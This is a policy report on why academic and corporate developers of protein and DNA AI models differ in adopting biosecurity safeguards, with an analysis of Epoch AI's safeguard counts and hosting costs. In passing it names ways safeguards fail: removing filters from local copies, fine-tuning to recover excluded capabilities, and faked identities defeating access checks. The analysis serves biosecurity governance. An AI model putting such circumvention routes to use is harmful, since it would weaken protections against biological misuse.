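# Why academic and corporate developers of biological AI models differ in adopting biosecurity safeguards

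## Biological AI models and the safeguards their developers are asked to adopt

Biological AI models are machine-learning models trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. Scientists use them in drug and vaccine development, agriculture and industrial biotechnology. Some are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives the example of a tool that helps vaccine developers by predicting how deadly a new virus is or how readily it spreads. Someone could also use the tool to design a more dangerous variant.

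Safeguards, or guardrails, are steps a developer can take to reduce misuse of a model. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024) found few in place. The field is large, with 1,196 models in the database behind Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Universities build most of the published models and seldom add safeguards, whereas some companies have released models with filtered training data, restricted servers or written risk reviews. This difference has several possible reasons, which call for different remedies.

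### What the models take in and put out

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of the twenty common kinds. ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, was trained to fill in hidden pieces of a very large number of proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence or three-dimensional structure, and ESM3 generates a complete protein. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a working green fluorescent protein generated by ESM3 whose sequence is only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein.

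Evo 2 does comparable work on DNA, which has an alphabet of four letters. A team led by the nonprofit Arc Institute trained it on about nine trillion letters from all domains of life. Evo 2 can estimate the effect of a mutation in a stretch of DNA or continue the stretch with new sequence. Researchers have used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo, to write complete genomes for a bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria), and 16 of the designs yielded viable viruses in the laboratory. ESM3 and Evo 2 are biological foundation models, meaning large models, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many tasks.

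Users make requests to a frontier LLM, one of the most capable general-purpose language models, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, in words that often reveal what they want, so its developer can train it to decline harmful requests. A biological sequence doesn't reveal the user's intent. The surface protein of a virus is the same string of letters whether a vaccine designer or an attacker types it in. Chan and colleagues therefore conclude that the methods used to teach chatbots to refuse transfer poorly to protein and DNA models, which have no representation of intent and no way to turn down a request. Refusal is imprecise even in chatbots. In a test called SPIKE-Bench, a language model's refusals were a poor guide to the likely risk of the protein sequences it wrote.

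The burden therefore falls on measures outside the model, and which of those a developer can use depends on what the developer hands over.

### Code, training data and weights

Developers usually call a model fully open source when they publish its code, training data and weights. Carter and Butchello treat the three separately because people can do different things with each.

The code contains the model's architecture and algorithms. It may be enough for a reviewer to judge whether the method is new, but the model does not work until someone trains it. A competent user who also has the training data and enough computing power can build a model that performs equally well. For a large model, the cost of computing may keep most people from doing this, so a developer can publish the code and data and still limit who has a working copy.

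Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model, share copies and remove built-in safeguards without the developer's knowledge. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 policy article in *Science* by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, points out that fine-tuning an open model often costs far less than training a large one from scratch. Once a developer has published open weights, which anyone may download, it cannot recall them because copies will be in circulation.

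The alternative to releasing a model's weights is an API-only model, which outsiders can use only by sending requests to the developer's server through an application programming interface (API). The developer keeps the weights, sees the requests and can cut a user off. Many biologists lack the hardware or programming skill to run downloaded weights, and Carter and Butchello expect a hosted version to reach more of them. However, hosting a model requires funding for the server.

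### The main safeguards

In a risk assessment, the developer reviews and documents how a model could be misused before deciding whether and how to release it. Ideally the assessment begins before training, while the developer can still change the design and data. The reviewer has to consider whether the model can do anything an attacker would want and how likely an attacker is to turn its output into real harm. This requires knowledge of likely attackers, the other tools they might combine with the model, and how people develop bioweapons and where they get stuck.

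Many developers have neither the experts nor the money for a full risk assessment, as Carter and Butchello concede. They offer a shorter method based on misuse scenarios for eight types of tool and some features that should raise concern, such as training on new experimental data or the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues prefer to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a virus to evade immunity, rather than use lists of named pathogens. They would start with the capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, and would ask how much the model adds to what an attacker could already get from older technology such as a search engine. They also report that the industry has no common method. The developers of Evo and of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein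 structure, each published a supplement on misuse with their model, but "risk assessment" could mean anything from a few cautious paragraphs to months of testing with outside experts.

Data exclusion means leaving selected sequences, usually viral or toxin sequences, out of the training data to weaken the model on them. Before training, the developer has to decide which sequences are dangerous, remove them and accept any resulting loss of performance. Deciding which are dangerous is probably the most awkward step. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) objects that individual developers have had to make such safety decisions in isolation, and proposes a shared classification of risky data. The makers of Evo, for instance, chose to leave out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. Many of the experts whom Carter and colleagues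 interviewed doubted that exclusion keeps a model weak on the missing sequences, because developers build these models to do well on things they have not seen.

Output filtering happens later, each time somebody runs the model. Software compares a new design with a database of sequences, structures or functions from known pathogens, then blocks a match or flags it for a person to examine. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' orders similarly. The developer needs the database, people to review flagged designs, and a server that handles every request, because users who run the model on their own machines might remove the filter by deleting a few lines of code. A great many developers would need a copy of the database, but a good list of dangerous functions would also help an attacker.

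Filtering is also limited because nobody can yet predict reliably from a sequence what the molecule will do, so a harmful design that resembles nothing in the database may pass. For this reason, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that filters are fundamentally unsuited to biology. They propose checking the users instead, as banks do under "know your customer" rules against money laundering.

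Managed access means giving access only to users who meet stated criteria, with stricter checks for riskier tools. It starts at release and continues for as long as the developer offers the model. For example, anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 on Google DeepMind's server, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. A developer that manages access has to write the criteria, find somebody to check applicants, draft a license that limits further copying and, for a hosted model, keep the servers running. Carter and Butchello sort tools into four risk levels and would leave the lowest open to everyone. They warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favor people at rich and established institutions.

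Chan and colleagues argue that once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it can no longer enforce monitoring, output filtering or the withdrawal of access, because each requires control of the model. A laboratory that has to publish its weights can therefore use only risk assessment and data exclusion, and fine-tuning can partly undo data exclusion. Researchers are looking for ways around this problem, including weight locking and watermarking. Weight locking alters the published weights so that fine-tuning recovers less of what the developer removed, though in tests informed attackers still recovered some of it. For watermarking, NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, Google DeepMind's proof of concept for marking AI-generated proteins without impairing their function, which is meant to help DNA suppliers with screening.

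### Outside guidance

Protein designers wrote the best-known guidance themselves. *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, also known as the Responsible AI x Biodesign commitments, appeared on March 8, 2024. It grew out of a summit that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held in October 2023. People from science publishers and the White House science office attended, according to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*.

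Signatories make ten commitments, including to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, to report concerning research, and to keep evaluating their own software for risks. Suggested ways to evaluate software include testing models before release and limiting the release of any model with a serious risk that its developer cannot resolve, but signatories may carry out the commitments however they choose. The statement also leans toward openness, since its signatories believe that the benefits of openly sharing scientific methods "strongly outweigh potential risks". A signatory who evaluated a model and found no dangers could release its weights publicly without breaking any commitment.

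By April 2025 the list of signers had 186 names, from universities, nonprofits, government laboratories, biotech firms and large technology companies. GeekWire noted that Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signers, though two are on the 2025 list. A signature does not imply endorsement by the signer's institution, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. A follow-up meeting in January 2025 led to *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, a set of recommended actions for scientists, policy staff and funders.

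The other main source is the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works on biological as well as nuclear threats. It published the 2024 paper by Carter and colleagues, a survey of possible safeguards based on interviews with more than 20 specialists, and the 2026 framework by Carter and Butchello, which works out managed access in detail. Carter and Butchello also advise funders to offer cheap or free hosting to developers who manage access properly.

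All of this guidance is voluntary. Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom had signed the biodesign statement as supporters, call such commitments meaningful but insufficient. They argue that academics are under pressure to publish quickly, that model developers lack biosecurity expertise, and that there is no standard way to evaluate the risk. They want mandatory evaluation for a narrow class of the most advanced models.

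### The developers, and five explanations

The people this guidance addresses work in different kinds of organizations. University laboratories include the Institute for Protein Design, whose RFdiffusion3 is among the recent releases listed in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026). The Arc Institute is a nonprofit research institute. Scientists at government laboratories such as Los Alamos and Argonne signed the biodesign statement. Biotech companies such as EvolutionaryScale and Generate Biomedicines depend on biology for their income, while biology is one of many activities at large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft.

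Academic and corporate developers overlap. The Arc Institute, Stanford University and the company Together AI jointly developed Evo. Patrick Hsu signed the biodesign statement under both the University of California, Berkeley, and the Arc Institute, and Gevorg Grigoryan signed under both Generate Biomedicines and Dartmouth College. Carter and Butchello list industry, nonprofits and government laboratories among the well-resourced developers who have assessed their own tools. Their list does not include universities, but it does not limit this work to companies either.

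Five explanations for the difference between universities and companies are worth testing, and they have different implications. If universities lack money, servers and trained staff, free hosting and expert help should lead them to adopt safeguards as companies do. Incentives would be harder to change, because funders and publishers often require open sharing, and even a well-funded laboratory would have to comply. If developers disagree about the risk, those who believe their model is harmless have no reason to restrict it, whatever their budget or their journal's rules.

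Commercial secrecy could explain the safeguards seen at companies. A firm that withholds its model weights to protect a product also keeps them from attackers, even if it never considered that risk. This protection would probably end once the firm no longer gains from secrecy. It is also possible that a developer's size or the kind of model predicts safeguards better than whether the developer is a university or a company.

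## How often universities and companies report safeguards

All five explanations assume that companies adopt safeguards more often than universities do, but no published count compares the two directly. The best available evidence is Epoch AI's database of 1,196 models, which leaves little doubt that safeguards are very rare on university models. It is less clear that company models have them much more often, because most of the safeguards in the database belong to frontier LLMs rather than biological AI models.

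### How Epoch AI built its database

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, released the database in February 2026 with funding from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grantmaker. It covers nine categories of models released since about September 2024. Nearly half of the models design proteins or small molecules. Other categories include tools that predict the properties of pathogens, and research agents, which are programs that use a language model to search the literature or plan experiments. Epoch AI also included frontier LLMs as general-purpose tools, so the database covers more than biological AI models in the strict sense.

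The researchers searched two academic search engines and a chemistry preprint server and found roughly 34,000 papers. They had an LLM, GPT-5-mini, sort the titles and abstracts into "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", kept the maybes, and then screened the full texts. They could not download 643 papers automatically, so they fetched 478 by hand and left out the other 165, which they would have had to buy individually. They then used another LLM, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to extract the details of each model, including any safeguards that its paper described.

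Under the instructions for this last step, a safeguard had to be a concrete action, such as removing dangerous viruses from the training data or blocking hazardous outputs. Stating only that the benefits of release outweighed the risks did not count, and neither did removing sequences simply to improve data quality.

The instructions also had no category for restricting who can use a model, although they listed data curation, testing before release, risk assessment and post-training measures. Epoch AI does report access restrictions, so its staff must have recorded some of them another way, perhaps while checking entries by hand. The count could still have missed models whose only safeguard was a restricted server. If companies rely on restricted servers more than universities do, such omissions would understate companies' safeguards more than universities'.

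People checked only part of Gemini's output. A researcher reviewed every field for 72 "notable" models, and the staff also checked every entry that reported a safeguard. These checks should have removed most false positives, but they would not have caught a safeguard that Gemini missed in an obscure paper or one that a developer described only on its website. The true number of models with safeguards is therefore probably somewhat higher than the published number.

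### The counts behind the percentages

Epoch AI found a documented safeguard for 3.2% of all models, a documented risk assessment for 2.5%, and a risk-related evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, for 2.3%. These groups overlap. The safeguard rate was 95% for frontier LLMs and 1.4% for all other models.

Epoch AI gives most of these results only as percentages. The model counts below are derived from those percentages, which fit only one set of whole numbers.

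| | Frontier LLMs | All other models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the database | 22 | 1,174 | 1,196 |
| With any safeguard | 21 (95%) | 17 (1.4%) | 38 (3.2%) |
| With a risk assessment | 18 (82%) | 12 (1.0%) | 30 (2.5%) |
| With a risk-related evaluation | 19 (86%) | 9 (0.8%) | 28 (2.3%) |

Frontier LLMs make up less than 2% of the database but more than half of the models with safeguards. People therefore cite two quite different safeguard rates from the same source, one with the LLMs and one without. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI for a rate below 1.5%, which matches the rate without the LLMs. That rate is the better one for a question about biological models.

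Of the 17 other models with safeguards, about 11 use post-training techniques, 6 were trained on filtered data and 1 filters its outputs as it runs. These counts add up to 18, so at least one model uses two methods. Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 are among the 6 trained on filtered data.

The number of biological AI models with a safeguard may be lower than 17. Under Epoch AI's instructions, post-training techniques include teaching a model to refuse requests and screening what users type for harmful intent, neither of which suits a protein or DNA model. The 1,174 "other" models include research agents such as Google's AI Co-Scientist, which runs on an LLM, and some of the 11 are probably agents like this.

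### How frontier LLMs inflate the corporate lead

Companies develop almost all frontier LLMs, so counting LLMs together with protein and DNA models gives companies a lead in reporting safeguards that comes entirely from the LLMs.

Suppose, for illustration, that companies built 100 of the 1,196 models, including all 22 LLMs, and that 1.4% of the remaining models had safeguards, whoever built them. About 22 of the 100 company models would have safeguards. That rate of 22% is about 15 times the university rate, even though companies and universities in this example safeguard biological models equally often.

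The 21 LLMs with safeguards reflect fewer than 21 separate decisions. The ones Epoch AI names, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, come from three large companies, each of which has released several models under broadly the same safety policy. Their methods also differ from those of biology developers. About 20 of the 21 LLMs have filters that work while the model runs, and 13 have access restrictions, whereas only one of the 17 other models has such a filter. Safeguards on LLMs are therefore poor evidence of what protein-design companies do with their models.

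Even with the LLMs excluded, the figures limit how high the university rate could be. Epoch AI found that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented models, followed by research institutes and corporations. If universities had built only half of the 1,174 models, but all 17 that have safeguards, their rate would still be just under 3%. The claim that few university models carry safeguards would therefore hold even if the data contained a good deal of error.

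The company rate is much less certain than the university rate. At least one of the 17 models with safeguards, the open version of ESM3, comes from a company. If companies built 100 biological models, their rate could be anywhere from 1%, which is no better than the universities' rate, to 17%, if all 17 models were theirs. Even at 17%, about five out of six company models would have no safeguard, so a lack of safeguards would be normal in both groups.

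### Prominent models are different

Epoch AI called a model notable if it came from a well-known group or person, if its paper had more than 100 citations or appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, or if its code had more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing software. It added some others at its own discretion. Companies are far more prominent among these 72 notable models than in the full list, and 35% of the 72 have safeguards. These two facts alone don't show that companies are more careful.

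The 35% of notable models with safeguards amounts to 25 models, of which as many as 21 could be frontier LLMs. At least four of the roughly 50 other notable models therefore have safeguards, or 8%, compared with about 1% of models outside the notable group that aren't frontier LLMs. Prominent biological models thus seem to have safeguards several times as often as obscure ones, though this estimate may rest on as few as four models.

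In an earlier Epoch AI announcement, Villalobos and Atanasov (2025) similarly wrote that the most capable biological models tended to have more safeguards, and gave ESM3 and AlphaFold 3 as examples. Both models came from companies, so the effect of a model's prominence is hard to separate from the effect of having a corporate developer. Google DeepMind may have restricted AlphaFold 3 because it is a company, or because any developer of such a famous model would expect scrutiny and have the means to respond.

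Comparing prominent university models with prominent company models, and obscure ones with obscure ones, would help separate the effect of prominence from that of developer type, but there are too few cases to do this. If only four notable biological models have safeguards, reclassifying one of them from company to university could reverse the result.

Epoch AI's method makes the confounding worse. One of its criteria for notability is having well-known creators, and its instructions to Gemini list such creators as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Profluent, Stanford, MIT and the Institute for Protein Design. The developer's identity therefore affects which models count as prominent. Researchers also reviewed the notable models by hand, so they were more likely to find a safeguard there than in a paper that only an LLM had processed.

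### What the database leaves out

Epoch AI has information about the developer for only 865 of the 1,196 models. For the other 331 (28%), someone would have to look up the authors before sorting the models by employer. Epoch AI also warns that it links models to organizations through their papers, which do not always list every contributing institution. A university model with an uncredited corporate partner would look purely academic.

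Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, ran into similar problems when they used Epoch AI's data at a hackathon. They found 361 protein-engineering models and assigned 103 of them to a country by hand, using the corresponding author's address. They noticed that selecting the protein-engineering category leaves out ESM3, because Epoch AI files it under general-purpose tools. ProteinMPNN, an influential design tool from the University of Washington, was missing altogether. It dates from 2022, outside the period the 2026 database covers.

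The public version of the database omits all information about safeguards, though researchers with a legitimate interest can request it. The omission is understandable, since a full list would show attackers which models have no safeguards, but it means outsiders cannot see which 17 models make up the 1.4% or who built them.

Models that companies keep to themselves are a larger omission. Epoch AI worked from papers and says it has limited insight into what biotech and pharmaceutical companies develop in-house. NTI notes that Nabla and Isomorphic Labs, for example, do not let outsiders use their latest models. NTI thinks this may prevent some misuse but may also make it harder to see what the models can do. Steph Guerra of the research institute RAND said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that much of what drug and biotech companies produce is proprietary,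 so access is already restricted. Guerra is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from academia.

Including these private models in the database would make companies look more restrictive, but not necessarily more careful, because outsiders don't know whether the developers considered misuse. Epoch AI seems to treat restricted access and safeguards as separate, since about 45 models in its database are API-only but only 38 have any safeguard. At least seven API-only models therefore have no documented safeguard.

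The count is also less reliable because Epoch AI lists each official variant of a model separately, and about one in five entries is a fine-tuned version of an existing model. As many as 58 of these fine-tuned versions start from ESM-2, an earlier protein model from Meta. A university group that adapts a model with filtered training data starts with whatever protection the filtering gives, but the count would include that safeguard only if the group's own paper described it. The group may also have undone that protection by training on new viral data, which the count would not show either.

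A reported safeguard may also not work. Epoch AI did not try to judge whether safeguards were effective, and Hanke and colleagues report that developers generally choose them ad hoc, without outside testing. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, objects more broadly that a catalogue records what developers report about safeguards, not necessarily what a model enables people to do. An obscure model for predicting enzyme stability counts the same as a model for predicting how a virus escapes immunity, though a missing safeguard matters far more for the virus model.

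### Other counts, and the missing breakdown

Epoch AI had surveyed safeguards once before its 2026 database. In January 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov reported that fewer than 3% of about 360 biological models had any safeguard, or about ten models at most. The two lists covered different kinds of models, so the change from "under 3%" to 1.4% is not evidence of a decline. The earlier list favored recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact, while the later one also included many minor models. Prominent models have safeguards more often, so a list weighted toward them will give a higher rate even if developers' behavior hasn't changed.

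The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure, 3% of 375 tools. The two figures may not be independent, because Epoch AI's older list contains nearly the same number of tools. The report does not divide the tools by type of developer.

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading tools for their potential for misuse. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 were rated "Red", which indicates high concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case assessment. A list like this would be better for comparing universities with companies, because it concentrates on models for which a safeguard might matter. But the published index does not name the tools, and RAND gives no safeguard rates by employer.

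*Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) lists safeguards alongside the names of organizations. For AlphaFold 3, for example, it lists a statement about dual-use risk, work with outside experts, evaluations and community consultations. It has only 10 to 20 entries, and its compilers began by looking for developers' public statements and practices on biosecurity. Developers who had done nothing were unlikely to be included, so the collection provides useful examples but can't be used to estimate how often universities and companies report safeguards.

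None of these sources breaks down safeguards by type of developer, and no published breakdown appears to exist. The main obstacle is access to the safeguard data. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, which covers the older list, describes a field that sorts developers into academia, industry, nonprofits, research collectives and industry-academia collaborations, defined as models with at least 30% of their authors from each side. By June 2025, Epoch AI had filled in this field for 355 of 368 models. Anyone who obtained the safeguard data could match it to these developer types in an afternoon.

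Doing the same for the 2026 database would take longer because developers are missing from it, but only the 17 models with safeguards would need to be looked up. They may be enough for a rough answer. If companies built a tenth of the 1,174 models that are not frontier LLMs, and were no more likely than other developers to add safeguards, they should account for one or two of the 17. They would account for five or more by chance only about 2% of the time. Finding five or more would therefore be good evidence that companies report safeguards more often on biological models, although the difference could still be due to the prominence of their models.

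## The cost and staffing of restricted access

Lack of money is the simplest explanation for why universities rarely adopt safeguards, and it explains the rarity of restricted access better than that of other safeguards. A laboratory can filter its training data or write a risk assessment once, before release, but running a server for vetted users costs money for as long as people use the model, often after the research grant has run out.

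In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, Rivera (2025), a policy researcher at the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, calls cost the biggest practical barrier to managed access and expects the servers alone to be too expensive for most academic groups. The group would also have to build and maintain an interface, probably without extra money or staff. A company that sells access can recover some of these costs from its customers, but a university group that gives its model away has no such income.

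### What a restricted server needs

The developer first needs computers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. A modest number may be enough. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dutch universities run language models for their own staff and students. The Nebula service at VU Amsterdam has two GPUs and serves up to about 35 people at once. Delft University of Technology runs several models on one machine with three GPUs. Protein and DNA models have different workloads, and the paper reports on a workshop rather than a survey, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that a small group could afford the hardware for a medium-sized model more easily than the staff to run it. The paper lists staffing, procurement, security and upkeep among the main burdens of local hosting, alongside the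 upfront cost.

Someone also has to build an interface that accepts a sequence, queues the job and returns the result, with accounts that limit access to approved users. Demand can change after launch. Blablador, a language-model service run by a German research center, had to limit how fast users could send requests once AI agents became common, because agents produce sudden bursts of work.

The server also has to be secure. If an attacker copies the model weights, the developer loses control of them, just as if it had published them. Approved users may also be a weak point. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models refuse risky biology requests, lists shared passwords and faked identities among the obstacles to restricting access by affiliation. It also notes that verifying a person's identity does not establish their intent.

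Users have to agree to license terms, but Carter and Butchello found no standard license for biological AI tools that a developer could copy. For riskier tools, they recommend terms that forbid further sharing, and suggest having users sign the terms rather than click "I agree". A laboratory would probably need a lawyer to draft these terms and check whether export controls apply to foreign users.

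Once the server is running, somebody has to vet applicants and watch how they use the model. Counting each user's requests is a cheap way to notice unusual activity, but a person still has to investigate it. Rivera doubts that model developers are equipped to judge which applicants are trustworthy.

Upkeep may be the hardest part of restricting access for a university, because the student who built the server will graduate. Carter and Butchello warn that even simple checks on users could be hard to maintain at institutions with few resources or high staff turnover. According to *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025), grants rarely fund infrastructure maintenance. A University of Virginia academic raises the same worry in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a response to NTI's framework, and adds that promotion committees would give little credit for such work.

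### The checks in NTI's framework

The cost of vetting depends on how many models require it and how thorough it has to be. In Carter and Butchello's January 2026 framework, both depend on the tool's risk level, and access conditions are less strict for people who use a model on a server than for those who download it.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on a server |
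|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad protein or DNA foundation model that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of a gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
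| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

The level 2 check establishes that a user is identifiable and legitimate. The developer confirms an email address or phone number automatically and looks for a link to a suitable institution or group. An institutional email address may be enough. If the institution is unfamiliar, the developer can look for its website.

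At level 3, the developer verifies the applicant's identity with more certainty, through a video call, a phone call or a government ID. The developer also looks for evidence that the applicant belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks. At level 4, the developer also verifies the project plan by asking for grant documents or evidence of institutional oversight, or by contacting a colleague who knows about the project. Carter and Butchello offer these as examples rather than fixed rules.

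The approach comes from companies that sell synthetic DNA. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes a growing consensus that these companies should identify every customer and verify the legitimacy and purpose of anyone who orders a potentially dangerous sequence. For such orders, the companies often go further than NTI's level 4 by asking for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer.

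Under NTI's levels, developers need not check anyone who wants a level 1 tool, or anyone who uses a level 2 tool on a server. Carter and Butchello also expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels. Most university models would therefore need little or no vetting, so a lack of staff to do it is a better explanation for missing safeguards on the few riskier models than on the rest.

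### Six organizations' experience

Before writing the framework, Carter and Butchello interviewed people at six organizations that had restricted access to biological data or tools, or were considering it. The two smallest had the most trouble with resources. One, an international organization, had tested DNA companies' screening with a tool that disguises the sequences of dangerous proteins. It had already spent staff time planning restricted access to the tool, and expected to spend more on each applicant and possibly on lawyers. The other, a foundation that shares datasets for training biological models, reported legal fees, hosting fees and a lot of administrative work. It restricted access mainly so that the scientists who produced the data could publish first. Because it mostly dealt with people it already knew, it had not yet needed a formal way to vet them.

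Two US national laboratories reported no significant difficulty with the cost or staffing of restricted access. One, which holds data and design tools for biodefense, had the computers, lawyers, staff and procedures it needed. The other, which runs a detailed model of epidemics for federal agencies, also had no significant trouble with resources, although each full run takes so much computing that it can't do many. Both said their problems were with scientific norms of openness or with publishing.

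The other two organizations were an international collaboration on vaccines and a funder that also develops biological models. Their main difficulties were governance across many countries and a lack of guidance on how to assess risk.

These interviews support the idea that restricting access is easier for an organization with lawyers, computing staff and established procedures. They also suggest that having these resources matters more than being a company, since the national laboratories are government institutions. But money was a main concern in only two of the six cases, and none of the six was a university laboratory. Carter and Butchello say academic developers lack the funding and infrastructure for managed access, but they base this on earlier studies.

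### A yearly budget for one model

A rough budget shows which of these costs matter most. The best evidence on prices is for user checks, because researchers have measured what similar checks cost for DNA orders. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) reports that a manual check cost an average of $14.04 per customer, or about 16 minutes of staff time at $54 an hour. The checks covered each customer's affiliation, email domain, relevant publications and sanctions status. This is much of what a level 3 check involves, apart from the call or ID.

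Suppose a university group hosts one model and receives 1,000 applications a year. A level 2 check takes five minutes and a level 3 check takes 30, including a short video call. The group rents two GPUs all year at $2 an hour each. An engineer spends a quarter of a full-time job on the server, and someone spends two hours a week investigating unusual use. All staff cost $54 an hour, and the group buys 20 hours of legal advice at $400 an hour. All these figures except the hourly wage are illustrative assumptions.

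| Yearly cost | With level 2 checks | With level 3 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Two rented GPUs | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Engineer, quarter time | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| Legal advice | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Looking into unusual use | $5,600 | $5,600 |
| Checking 1,000 applicants | $4,500 | $27,000 |
| **Total** | **about $81,000** | **about $104,000** |

NTI's framework allows a lighter check for a hosted model, so the first column would suit a model at risk level 3 and the second would suit one at risk level 4.

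If the group has a $250,000 annual research grant, the server would take about a third of it with level 2 checks and about two fifths with level 3 checks. Few laboratories could give up that much for a service that produces no new research. With a $500,000 grant, the shares would fall to about 16% and 21%, which is still a lot for one model. On these assumptions, Rivera is right that a typical group could not pay for a restricted server out of its ordinary research money.

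Most of the cost is the $63,000 for the GPUs and the engineer, which the group would need even for an unrestricted server. Vetting makes up a smaller share, about 6% of the total for Level 2 checks and about a quarter for Level 3 checks.

With 10,000 applicants instead of 1,000, level 2 checks would cost $45,000 and level 3 checks $270,000, more than the whole grant. A free model would therefore cost more to protect as it became more popular, without bringing in any more money. Difficult cases could also raise the cost. *AI to screen DNA orders*, a funding proposal by Acelas, says that DNA companies report spending up to several hours of trained staff time on a flagged order. If 50 of the 1,000 applicants each took an extra three hours, that would add about $8,000. The allowance for investigating unusual use may also be too low. When the US government asked for comments on DNA screening,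 many respondents said the greatest cost was having experts review false alarms, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*.

AI could make the checks cheaper. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with human experts at checking the profiles of 41 life scientists. The best model raised the right flags 90.2% of the time and the experts 89.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few profiles. The cost per customer fell to $1.18, including a person's time to review the AI's report. At that price, level 3 checks on 1,000 applicants would cost about $14,000 instead of $27,000, and most of the $14,000 would go on video calls. The AI missed more email problems with Chinese customers, largely because researchers in China more often use personal addresses. Using AI for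 the checks also wouldn't reduce the cost of the server and the engineer.

### If a small group cannot pay

The cost matters most if restricted access becomes compulsory. In *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) warned the US government that small academic groups may be unable to run mandatory access controls, which could leave a model "unavailable to anyone". They wrote on behalf of researchers associated with Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 academic and private laboratories that develops widely used protein design software.

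The warning is plausible. A group that is barred from publishing its weights and can't afford a server has no legal way to share its model, so vaccine researchers would lose access along with any attackers. But the warning is about the effects of a binding rule, and the guidance described so far is voluntary. Under voluntary guidance, a group short of money would publish its weights openly, because that is the cheapest way to share the model. Curtis and colleagues ask for outside support if academic models need user checks. They also want any controls to leave other researchers free to build on the models, which is harder when a server hides the weights.

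### Sharing the cost

A group that cannot run its own server may be able to use somebody else's. The cheapest option is Hugging Face, a company whose site stores more than 2 million AI models free of charge and lets developers require users to register and accept a license before downloading. For a level 2 model, the group would need no GPUs of its own. It would only have to write the license and check applicants' affiliations, which comes to $12,500 a year in the example above, including legal advice. This safeguard is modest, because the developer would still lose control of every downloaded copy, but a laboratory could adopt it without much money. Cost is therefore a weak explanation for leaving a level 2 model completely open.

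Somebody would have to run the funder-paid hosting that Carter and Butchello recommend for riskier models. Rivera suggests the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which have large computers and experience with classified research. Presentation slides published by the National Academies also say that managed access needs funded platforms and that government should pay for them. But a government host might deter some users. Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that foreign scientists could find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government. One said that some researchers may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

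*Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, by Carter and Olsen, describes an AI platform for vaccine development that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines worldwide, is building. Users will face stricter checks for riskier data and tools. CEPI has to restrict access anyway to protect clinical records, human genomes and companies' proprietary data, so it can use many of the same contracts and controls for biosecurity. A university group with one protein model usually has no such contracts or controls to build on. Technical work on the platform has only just begun, and Carter and Olsen say CEPI found no ready-made solution to copy.

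NTI also wants to show that a shared platform can work. Yassif, a senior adviser to NTI, wrote a month after the framework appeared that NTI would define the risk levels more clearly and develop a demonstration platform with partners. This work may eventually help university developers, but it can't have affected their earlier decisions.

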